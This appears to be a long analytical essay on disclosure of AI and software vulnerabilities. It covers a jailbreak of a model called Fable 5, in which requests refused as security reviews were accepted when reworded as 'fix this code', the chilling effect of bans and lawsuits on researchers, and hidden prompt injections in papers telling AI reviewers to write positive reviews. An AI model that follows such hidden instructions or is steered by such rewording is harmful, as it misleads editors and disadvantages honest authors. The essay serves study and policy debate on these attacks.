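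Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who had criticized Microsoft's threat in May. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that Amazon's researchers had given the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the fixes.

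Moussouris wrote that the model's behavior was "not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended". According to Axios' sources, US officials and Amazon saw the same behavior as a threat to national security.

Both descriptions are possible because testing a repair can also demonstrate an attack. A locksmith checks a new lock by trying the method that opened the old one. Under its own rules, Anthropic treats fixing simple or known flaws as benign but exploit development as "high-risk dual use". A request to fix code can move from the first category to the second.

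Amazon's technique probably counts as a jailbreak, because Fable had refused similar help when the researchers asked more directly. Moussouris could still be right that the help was ordinary defensive work, because a jailbreak only has to get past the developer's restrictions, and those may be too strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the behavior a "borderline case" in the filters' safety margin, where Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

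Anthropic also tested whether the technique gave attackers anything new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had obtained working exploit code for one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, keeping Amazon's prompts secret protected very little.

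This is useful evidence about rediscovery, but it doesn't show that weaker models can find any flaw that Fable can. The researchers gave Fable particular pieces of code with flaws that were already known or had been planted for the test. Finding an unknown flaw in a program with millions of lines is much harder. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to show that the danger was small. However, in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos and other security specialists supported its claim, saying that rival models had the same ability.

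Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new filter partly supported her prediction. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during everyday programming. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

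Keeping the report private protected the technique from attackers, but it also meant almost nobody could challenge the government's reading of it. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, but it had chosen her. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, and Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. If Amazon had given even a few independent experts access before the order, they could have tried the same prompts on other models within hours.

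### Releasing less, later or to fewer people

Researchers who don't want to stay silent or disclose everything at once can publish a summary, wait before releasing the details, or share them only with people they trust.

| Release | What outsiders can check | What attackers gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Very little | A hint about where to look | Readers must trust the author |
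| Details after a delay | Everything, once the deadline passes | Nothing new until then | There may still be no fix |
| Details to vetted readers | The readers can repeat the test | Little, unless someone leaks | Whoever picks the readers can exclude critics |

Publishing only a summary hinders attackers more with ordinary software than with jailbreaks. If a researcher reveals only that a payment program mishandles memory, a thief still has to find the fault and write an exploit, which could take weeks. A jailbreak may be just an idea in everyday language, so a clear summary can give most of it away. The note on VU#667211 leaves out the full prompts but explains the ideas behind both jailbreaks in a few sentences. This was enough to warn the companies' customers, but a patient reader could probably have used it to write similar prompts.

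Delaying publication works best when someone enforces the deadline. Google generally publishes the flaws it finds within 90 days of telling the vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to act. But a finder that sets its own deadline can also fail to enforce it. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had made 23,019 findings in other people's software, and it opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. According to VulnCheck, more than 150 entries had since passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had published no updates to the ledger. VulnCheck sells information about exploits, so it benefits from more disclosure, but its criticism of the missed deadlines is fair. Some maintainers may have needed more time, but Anthropic could have said so without revealing any flaw.

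For AI, the value of waiting also depends on how quickly other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been very serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero for danger because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. Details that are too dangerous to publish now may be fairly harmless six months later, even if nobody has fixed the model.

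Anthropic's example comes from its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which measures how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. On the last measure, a public technique gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The scale makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a researcher was right to publish, because it counts publication only as a risk and leaves out the benefits of warning users and letting others check the claim.

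Sharing attack details only with vetted readers avoids some of these problems if the vendor does not choose all the readers. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible Fable jailbreaks, but Anthropic's own staff review them. The US government is planning a clearinghouse that would probably sort reports about jailbreaks and prompt injection. It could send a report to several affected companies at once and ask an outside expert to repeat the test before officials act on the report.

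What a researcher should publish, and when, depends on who can act on the information. If a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak its user's files, users can protect themselves after a general warning, without seeing the exact instruction. If a jailbreak works on several hosted models, the researcher could tell every company privately, give them a few weeks to adjust their filters, and then publish the success rates but share the prompts only with vetted testers. Waiting achieves much less for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the old copies after a fix. In that case, the researcher has to decide whether the prompts are safe to publish at all.

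## Do bans deter researchers from disclosing weaknesses?

Some researchers settle the question of how much to publish by publishing nothing, because they are afraid of losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Critics of bans argue that this fear leaves everyone less safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders find weaknesses that AI companies miss or leave unfixed.
2. Sanctions make disclosure more costly for researchers.
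3. Researchers respond by testing less, staying silent or publishing anonymously.
4. Official reporting channels do not make up the loss.

If all four are true, bans leave systemic weaknesses in place, including some that affect many companies' models at once. There is good evidence that fear changes what some researchers do, but much less evidence about how many flaws go unreported as a result. Most of the studies are also about legal action, and researchers may react differently to losing an account.

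### What outsiders find

In their 2024 proposal for protecting researchers, Longpre and colleagues listed flaws that outsiders had found in AI models after release. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data. Researchers also removed a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service, in ways the developer could not detect. Longpre and colleagues argued that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to anticipate how people around the world will use a model.

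Companies also invite outsiders to test models before release, but mainly where the work matches their own priorities, according to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). Those priorities can differ from the problems reported in public. Piao and colleagues compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 320 reported incidents and found that the policies focused on technical flaws, while most incidents involved harmful or misleading content.

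Vendors sometimes don't fix a weakness even after someone reports it. According to Piao and colleagues, one team told several companies that hidden characters could mislead their language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

The best objection is that companies now need outsiders less because AI can search for flaws on its own. *Above the Parapets* (2026), an article from the advocacy group disclose.io, cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. But Anthropic was an outsider to those projects. Only 97 of the flaws had a patch at the time, so faster discovery had not yet led to many repairs. Searching code is also different from discovering that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language its developers don't speak.

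Outsiders clearly find some important weaknesses, but nobody has shown how many of these the companies would have found anyway. This makes it hard to say how much losing a researcher harms the public.

### What a sanction costs

An account ban can cost a researcher fairly little. Reid Southen, the artist who investigated Midjourney's copied images, said three bans had cost him nearly $300. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reports that the first ban came within eight hours of when he investigated and posted the results. A researcher with several projects on one model can lose much more.

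Legal action can be far worse than a ban. The disclose.io archive *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents as of July 6, 2026. In one, four computer science students privately reported flaws in FreeHour, a timetable app, gave the company 90 days to fix them and asked about a reward. FreeHour said its lawyers had advised it to treat the deadline and the mention of payment as a possible threat and to tell the police. Officers searched three of the students' homes. In another case, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found that a company's software exposed its customers' data.

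The archive shows that researchers can suffer badly even after reporting a weakness privately, but it is a poor measure of how often this happens. It covers legal threats, so an account ban alone doesn't qualify. Some entries only loosely fit that category, such as a dispute over web addresses that contained a chip designer's name. Two entries cover the same Missouri case, in which the governor accused a journalist of hacking. The archive also counts Microsoft's ambiguous statement about Nightmare-Eclipse as a threat.

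The archive also misses many cases. It has no incident dated between late July 2024 and late May 2026. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) describes a small online survey that two journalists ran one winter during that gap. Of the 90 researchers who answered, 52% (about 47 people) said they had received a legal threat at some point. That is nearly two-thirds of the number of incidents in the archive. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but most of these threats probably never became public.

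Publicity sometimes hurts the company instead. In 2020, the voting app company Voatz clashed with MIT researchers who had found flaws in its software. Voatz withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers, and some of those involved said it had reported one of them to the FBI. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its bug bounty platform, according to Simpson. Researchers can't count on such support, however, and it usually comes after the threat has already deterred them.

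### An invented example: who falls silent first?

Suppose researchers publish a finding only if the benefit to them exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a sanction multiplied by the damage it would do. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, each person below would gain 3 points of reputation and satisfaction from publishing and face a 5% chance of a sanction.

| Researcher | Loss if sanctioned | Expected loss | Decision |
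|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a spare account | 2 | 0.1 | Publishes |
| Employee whose company has lawyers | 40 | 2 | Publishes |
| Doctoral student whose thesis depends on the model | 100 | 5 | Stays silent |

Anyone who would lose more than 60 points stays silent, so the penalty first deters the people with the most to lose, however careful they are. It hardly affects the hobbyist, who would still publish if the chance of a ban rose to 50%, because the expected loss would be only 1 point. A company that responds to reckless posts by banning more people may lose the student's findings and still get the hobbyist's.

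The student could also publish anonymously. This might be worth only 1 point, because the student gets no credit, but it might also cut the chance of a sanction to 0.5%. The expected loss is then 0.5 points, so this is better for the student than silence. The public still gets the warning, but readers can't assess the author and the company can't easily ask questions.

The company could also change the student's decision without giving up bans. If it made fewer mistakes and the chance of a ban fell to 2%, the expected loss would be 2 points and the student would publish. A one-month suspension that left the student's data intact might reduce the loss from 100 points to 50, which would be just enough to change the decision.

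Real researchers don't know the odds, and they may react more to a single frightening story than to a percentage. They also consider mainly their own gain. A finding that protects a million users might be worth only 3 points to the student, so a fairly small personal risk can stop a researcher from publishing work with a large public benefit.

The odds also differ between people. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tested this indirectly in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They had two academics and two independent researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a consumer product, such as a printer, drone or smart toy. The researchers emailed a suitable manager at each company, and three of the four sent a letter to companies that didn't reply.

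The analysis covered 53 companies. It excluded those that might never have received the request and those with which the team ended the exchange, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Most companies ignored the independent researchers. This suggests that academics are less likely than independent researchers to face sanctions for the same test, which partly offsets their larger potential loss.

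But there were only four researchers, so the gap could partly reflect their reputations or the countries they worked in. A company that ignores a request also may not be planning to sue. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, and two of them feared retribution from companies that they regularly dealt with and that funded some of their projects. A survey about lawsuits can easily miss this fear of losing goodwill and money.

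### What researchers do when they are afraid

Park and Thomas (2026) give the most detailed accounts in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk, along with 8 lawyers and other professionals who support such researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and covered 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades.

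Researchers described abandoning projects, withholding findings and avoiding whole subjects. One said, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Some had kept vulnerabilities to themselves because they were afraid to report them, which Park and Thomas call "stockpiling". Three had been offered large sums for their stockpiles and their silence. One who refused said the money could have moved a whole family to a better neighborhood. In such cases, the flaw stays unfixed because the researcher is afraid to report it, and criminals or foreign governments can try to bribe the researcher.

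In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), participants mentioned contract law, especially terms of service, more often than any other legal risk, including hacking laws. This finding is relevant to AI bans because AI companies also cite their terms to justify bans. But the threat of losing a $20 subscription may not deter a researcher who fears a breach-of-contract suit.

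Because Park and Thomas deliberately chose people who had experienced legal risk, they can show how fear affects research but not how often. They say their data does not allow quantitative comparisons, so disclose.io's claim that stockpiling is happening "at scale" goes further than the interviews support. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an earlier Center for Democracy & Technology project that interviewed 20 security researchers, some of whom reported flaws through intermediaries or kept them from the public. That project found many participants by asking the first few to suggest others, so it can't show how common these practices are either.

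The best source of numbers is the other half of the 2017 study, in which Gamero-Garrido and colleagues emailed 1,369 people who had posted to security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110 vulnerability researchers. About 49% had feared legal action over their work, 22% had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid a particular target.

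The questionnaire listed the legal reason for avoiding a target alongside four others, such as a lack of data or computing equipment, to hide the survey's main subject. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others, which makes it less likely that they were agreeing with whatever they read. In their comments, some described keeping quiet about weaknesses for a long time. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Others released their work anonymously or gave it to a journalist.

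However, only 8% of those invited are in the final sample, so the 38% figure depends heavily on who chose to answer. If nobody else on the list had ever avoided a target, the true share would be about 3%, though that is an extreme assumption. Even among the respondents, legal risk did not drive most decisions, and nearly a third of those who had feared legal action said it had never led them to avoid a target.

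*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports a larger survey, from 2016, of 414 researchers. It was conducted by a working group of companies, researchers and civil liberties advocates convened by the NTIA, a US government agency. Of the respondents, 60% cited possible legal action as a reason for hesitation, but 92% usually reported flaws to the vendor or through a third party. Another 4% usually went straight to the public, and only 4% usually told nobody.

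Advocates often quote the 60% figure without the exact wording of the question. Simpson writes that these researchers gave legal threats as a reason they "might decline to work with a vendor", and the working group's summary is similar. The question asked what reasons for hesitation "occur to you" when considering a report, and respondents could select as many as they liked. A researcher who hesitated over legal threats but still reported the flaw would count toward both the 60% and the 92%. The working group concluded that fear was not a barrier in itself, though it might push some researchers away from their usual choice.

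The 4% figure also relies on researchers' descriptions of what they usually did, so someone who reported nine flaws and hid one would count as a person who reports. The survey attracted people with disclosure experience, and those who had given up on disclosing had little reason to take part.

Doe and Whittaker's survey gives the strongest evidence that threats often fail. Of the respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. The group includes some journalists, since 22 of the 112 respondents were reporters. Some of those who did retract had no lawyer, and in other cases the employer chose to retract to avoid a lawsuit. But 44% of all respondents said the fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. That figure covers threats from criminals as well as companies, so the fear was not always of a sanction.

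These results are easier to reconcile if fear mostly deters researchers before they start a project. By the time a lawyer's letter arrives, the researcher has spent months on the work and is often determined to publish. A researcher who drops a target before starting gives up much less and has nothing to retract. A study of retractions would miss this lost research, and so would a count of undisclosed flaws, because nobody has found the flaw yet.

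In July 2021, China introduced rules that placed new burdens on people who report vulnerabilities. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied whether Chinese researchers then reported less. It counted the names that five large vendors credited in their patch releases and tentatively concluded that the rules had made no difference, according to SC Magazine's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*.

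This count seriously challenges the deterrence argument, because many observers had expected the rules to discourage disclosure. But it covers only about a year, and some of the patches may have fixed flaws that researchers had reported before the rules began. The rules could also have had more effect on reports to small vendors, since large ones have well-established reporting channels. Unlike a ban, a rule about how to report a flaw leaves a researcher free to keep working.

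There is little evidence about account bans in particular. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that some AI researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some shared findings only with close contacts, and some studied milder subjects than the ones they thought important, such as text instead of more disturbing images. These effects all fit the invented example. The last is especially worrying because the published research would look healthy while neglecting the most dangerous flaws. Longpre and colleagues based these observations on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues, and did not count how many people had changed their plans.

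### Can official channels make up the loss?

A researcher afraid of a ban could in principle report a flaw through an official channel and leave the rest to the company. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Reporting the same flaw to several companies meant completing several forms, which ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

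Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Researchers who fear a ban from OpenAI or Google would have to identify themselves to the company or report somewhere else. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, but this is of little use if the company takes a long time to agree to a disclosure date.

Many companies don't want the reports. Some AI vendors have no reporting channel, and Piao and colleagues found that only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. Among the policies that covered harmful output, fewer than half accepted reports of it.

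A company can also use its channel to keep a finding secret. Some software companies direct all reports to a bug bounty platform and then require a confidentiality agreement that can stop the researcher from ever publishing, according to Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025). Such agreements are not always enforceable, but a student without a lawyer is unlikely to challenge one. In Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' permission experiment, four of the 15 companies that agreed to testing wanted editorial control over the published results, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

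Some reporting channels fail because too many people use them. The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, stopped taking reports through HackerOne at the end of January 2026 because AI-generated junk had overwhelmed them. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, about one report in six was genuine in early 2025, but only one in twenty or worse by the end of the year. A careful report can easily get lost among nineteen bad ones, and a company receiving that many has a good reason to exclude some of the people who send bad reports.

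The best objection is that reporting channels are improving, partly with the companies' help. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI, an open-source form that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and coordinators. Researchers can report anonymously and provide as few as six pieces of information. If companies adopt the form widely, it could spare researchers much of the trouble of finding the right channel and repeating the same work.

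Reporting channels with better forms can bring out some findings that researchers would otherwise be afraid to disclose, but they can't make up for tests that researchers never run. A researcher who loses an account can still tell CERT/CC about a flaw found last month but can't look for new ones in a model that runs only on the company's servers.

### What bans can do well

Some research should be deterred, which the deterrence argument does not account for. A ban is useful if the threat of exclusion persuades a team not to deceive a volunteer forum or copy a company's salary records. Communities and companies have few other penalties that they can impose quickly, and the Linux ban on the University of Minnesota got fast results.

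The risk of a sanction also makes some people more careful. Park and Thomas's participants recommended getting legal advice early, collecting less data and reading the terms of service before starting. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents had never received a threat and attributed this to coordinated disclosure or to publishing under their organization's name. They may have been lucky, but much of what they describe is good practice that also protects users.

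Clear rules can also encourage research. NTIA's working group suggested that the main benefit of a bug bounty may be that researchers know what they are allowed to do, and that the money matters less. In the invented example, if the company almost always spares careful testers, the student's chance of a ban might fall to 1%, for an expected loss of 1 point, and the student publishes. If the student instead tests on strangers' accounts and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss is 50 points and the student stops. With clear rules, the same ban deters testing on strangers' accounts without deterring careful research.

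Bans encourage researchers to be careful only if the company can tell careful researchers from careless ones. OpenAI banned and then reinstated a researcher who took apart a television's software, which is a reason to doubt that it can. Unpredictable bans give researchers little reason to be careful, because care does not reliably protect them.

Some people keep publishing after being banned or threatened. Southen went on criticizing Midjourney after his bans, and Nightmare-Eclipse released more exploits after losing two accounts. After receiving a threat meant to ensure silence, one of Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' respondents wrote, "So, I obviously did the exact opposite". Defenders of bans can cite such cases to argue that the chilling effect is exaggerated. But the cases also weaken the argument that bans protect the public, since reckless researchers can ignore a penalty as easily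 as determined ones.

A ban can also lead a researcher to disclose flaws publicly instead of reporting them privately. In the 2016 survey, more than a quarter of researchers had at some point gone public because a vendor missed a deadline, and poor communication was the usual reason for abandoning private reporting. A company that closes the account a researcher uses to report flaws makes public disclosure more likely.

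The deterrence argument is strongest against permanent and unpredictable bans on people who need a particular model for their work. It is much weaker against a short suspension for breaking a specific rule, such as opening other users' files. The evidence does not show how many weaknesses remain unfixed because of either penalty.

### How to measure the effect of account bans

A better study would record what researchers do instead of asking what they fear. Jonathon Penney took this approach to government surveillance by studying how Wikipedia use changed after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations, and he describes strong evidence of a chilling effect in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. The Atlantic Council did something similar for vulnerability research by counting credits on patches.

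A university could recruit 1,000 researchers who had already published tests of AI models. An AI company would promise half of them, chosen at random, not to close their accounts for careful testing within stated limits. The others would keep the ordinary terms for a year and then receive the same promise, so the experiment would not involve punishing anyone.

The university would count each person's private reports and publications during the year, have independent experts grade them by severity, and record the subjects tested. It would include work on other companies' models, because a researcher who switches from testing Claude to testing Gemini has not stopped disclosing. It would also count complaints and harmful incidents in both groups, since the promise might encourage recklessness. Suppose 50 of the 500 people under ordinary terms disclosed a serious flaw, and 75 of the 500 with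 the promise did. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in sixty, so fear of a ban would be a likely explanation.

This would measure the effect of the threat of a ban, but not of losing an account. To measure the effect of losing an account, the company could give the university anonymized records of accounts that its filter had scored for suspicious activity. If the company suspends everyone who scores 90 or more, researchers who scored 89 should be very similar to those who scored 90, except that those who scored 90 lost access. The university could compare what the two groups published over the next two years and check whether their regular co-authors also changed subjects.

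Both parts of the study have problems. Researchers who trust neither the company nor the university would not enroll, and bans may affect them most. Participants talk to one another, so those who had not received the promise could hear about it and feel reassured or more nervous. A single company may have too few researchers who score close to the threshold for a useful comparison, so the university would need records from several companies. It would also need a contract that lets it publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

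## Does academic freedom protect a researcher from a ban?

Academic freedom rarely gives a professor an enforceable claim against a company that bans their account for testing a chatbot, though appealing to it can persuade the company to reconsider. Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to teach, do research and publish without punishment for their conclusions. It mainly restrains the universities that employ them and the states that govern them.

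### What the main texts promise

In the United States, the standard text on academic freedom is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed on by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", and "teachers" includes university researchers who don't teach. Professors who do research for money should first reach an understanding with their university, so those who seek bug bounties would be wise to ask first. The most practical protection is the dismissal procedure, under which a university should dismiss a tenured professor only for adequate cause and should provide written charges and a hearing if the facts are in dispute.

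A wide range of educational organizations have endorsed the Statement, according to the encyclopedia article *Academic Freedom and Tenure*. The Statement can bind a university that writes it into contracts or faculty rules, but it is not a law. In 1967, the US Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment." The First Amendment restrains government, including public universities, but not private companies.

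UNESCO's 1997 Recommendation on university staff is the only international instrument that defines academic freedom, according to Education International, a federation of teachers' unions. The definition, found in ILO and UNESCO's *The ILO/UNESCO Recommendation concerning the Status of Teachers (1966)* (2016), covers teaching, research, publication and criticism of one's own institution. The Recommendation still requires researchers to follow recognized principles of research ethics. It is not a treaty, so UNESCO's member states are not legally bound to follow it.

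Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has more legal force. It requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom "be respected". According to the official explanation in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, this right comes mainly from freedom of thought and expression, and lawmakers can limit it on the same grounds as freedom of expression. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Eurac Research notes that some lawyers see little practical role for Article 13 because the EU has only modest powers over science.

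The court cases in *Academic freedom in Europe* are disputes with governments. Turkish scholars went to the European Court of Human Rights after losing their university jobs for signing a peace petition. The EU's Court of Justice considered Article 13 after Hungary forced out the Central European University.

None of these texts requires OpenAI or Reddit to keep a professor as a customer. A private platform can usually choose its users, although some EU rules limit this. The American and UNESCO texts also do not cover people who work outside universities, such as Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned.

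This problem has grown because researchers increasingly need access to systems owned by the companies they study. A historian can usually work in a library the university owns, but someone who studies a social network or a hosted AI model needs an account with the company. The company can quickly end the project by closing that account, even if the university leaves the researcher free to continue.

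### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2021, Facebook banned researchers at New York University in a dispute about political advertising rather than attacks on AI. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor, had helped create Ad Observer, a browser add-on that Facebook users installed to share the political ads they saw. Journalists could look up the results on a public site, the Ad Observatory. On August 3, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and the project's lead engineer.

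Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons for the ban in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the add-on evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including those of people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the tool in 2020, and that October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. They had much more notice than most people whom AI companies have banned.

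The researchers' lawyers disputed the privacy claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* (2021), describing the data as limited, anonymous and shared by consenting users. Both sides could be partly right. An ad can display the name of whoever placed it, and a volunteer cannot consent for that person. But someone who pays to spread a political message has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who posts a family photograph.

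The timing also looks bad for Facebook. The deadline in its letter passed on November 30, 2020, but the company closed the accounts eight months later, hours after Edelson told it that she and McCoy were studying disinformation on the platform around the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook says it spent those months trying to find a solution. That is plausible, and the timing does not prove retaliation, but Facebook should have expected people to suspect it.

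Facebook had offered the researchers another dataset, which Clark called more comprehensive than theirs. A group of U.S. senators questioned that claim in their *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021), citing reports that the data covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. An advertiser who wants to tell different voters different things would use ads with such small audiences.

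Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with the privacy program required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days after the ban, Levine, the agency's acting head of consumer protection, replied to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). By then, Facebook had conceded that the order did not force the ban. It still maintained that the privacy program ruled out the research, according to Silicon UK's *Regulator ‘Disappointed’ With Facebook Over NYU Fracas*.

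Levine's letter removed Facebook's best excuse but did not restore the accounts. He wrote that it was not the agency's role to settle individual disputes between Facebook and others. Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reported that researchers at Princeton gave up a study of political ads after Facebook cited the same order as a reason not to negotiate data access. Academic freedom could have protected Edelson and McCoy if New York University had tried to stop their work, but it did not help them with Facebook.

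### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scholars also punish one another, mostly through conferences and journals. Academic freedom covers both sides of these disputes, since it includes the freedom to publish research, to judge other researchers' work, and to set rules for judging it. Researchers judge work through peer review, in which experts read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. Some overworked reviewers give the paper to a chatbot instead, often against the rules, and some authors have exploited this by hiding instructions for the chatbot in their papers.

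Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most worked in computer science. The instructions were in white or extremely small text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers, all of which asked for a favorable review.

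A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called hiding AI prompts in papers inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Some outsiders sympathized. A guest writer in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) compared the practice to a sting operation that affects only reviewers who are not doing their job. The statistician Andrew Gelman found the practice understandable, according to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*.

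In *Publication Ethics*, ICML's organizers called it misconduct to hide an instruction in a paper to win a favorable review, even though they had forbidden reviewers to use AI. They compared it to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. As with bribery, the harm is not limited to bad reviewers. Honest authors compete for places at the same conference, and one of them may lose a place to someone who hid such an instruction.

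The penalties have become harsher, and reviewers have received most of the ones with published numbers.

| Where | Who hid the text, and why | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Authors, to get good reviews | A handful of accepted papers found; none rejected; authors reported to the conference's board |
| ICML 2026 | Authors, for any manipulation of an AI | Possible rejection of all an author's papers |
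| A biomechanics journal, 2026 | Authors, to get a good review | Paper retracted |
| ICML 2026 | Organizers, to catch reviewers using AI | 795 reviews deleted, 497 papers rejected, 51 reviewers removed |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Organizers, to catch reviewers using AI | No figures reported |

ICML was lenient in 2025 because it discovered the problem about a week before the conference, when authors had probably already booked their travel. ICML's rules for 2026, *Peer-review Ethics*, let the organizers reject every paper by an author involved in prompt injection, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

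The retraction followed a discovery by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that he found a tiny instruction in a preprint's figure, printed in the same color as the graph. The journal's version no longer contained it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after the authors confirmed inserting the text, according to Tomorrow’s Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

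Hidden instructions do not always work. In one experiment that Lin cites, manipulated text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test they had no effect when the user asked the AI for criticism. Lin argues that the attempt is misconduct whether or not it works. That seems right for deciding whether an author did wrong, though an attempt that changed no decision did less damage.

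None of this prevents researchers from studying the weakness. ICML doesn't forbid research on risky subjects, but it expects authors to discuss the dangers and encourages them to suggest remedies. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how easily authors could sway AI reviewers. Researchers can learn a good deal about the attack by running such a test offline, without taking anyone's place at a conference. An author who puts the same text in a real submission is trying to influence a decision that affects other people.

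### The organizers' own traps

In 2026, ICML's organizers used hidden instructions themselves to catch reviewers who broke a ban on AI. They assigned reviewers to one of two policies, one banning AI and the other allowing it for limited purposes, and imposed the ban only on people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any AI to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer writing without AI would almost never use both by accident.

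The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and the organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the organizers rejected the 497 papers connected to them. They completely removed any reviewer who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews.

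Many other reviewers probably broke the ban without being caught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey after the conference admitted using AI. If half of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers were under the ban and the survey was representative, about 1,900 people broke it, nearly four times as many as the organizers caught. The trap mainly caught people who gave the whole file to a chatbot and copied out the answer.

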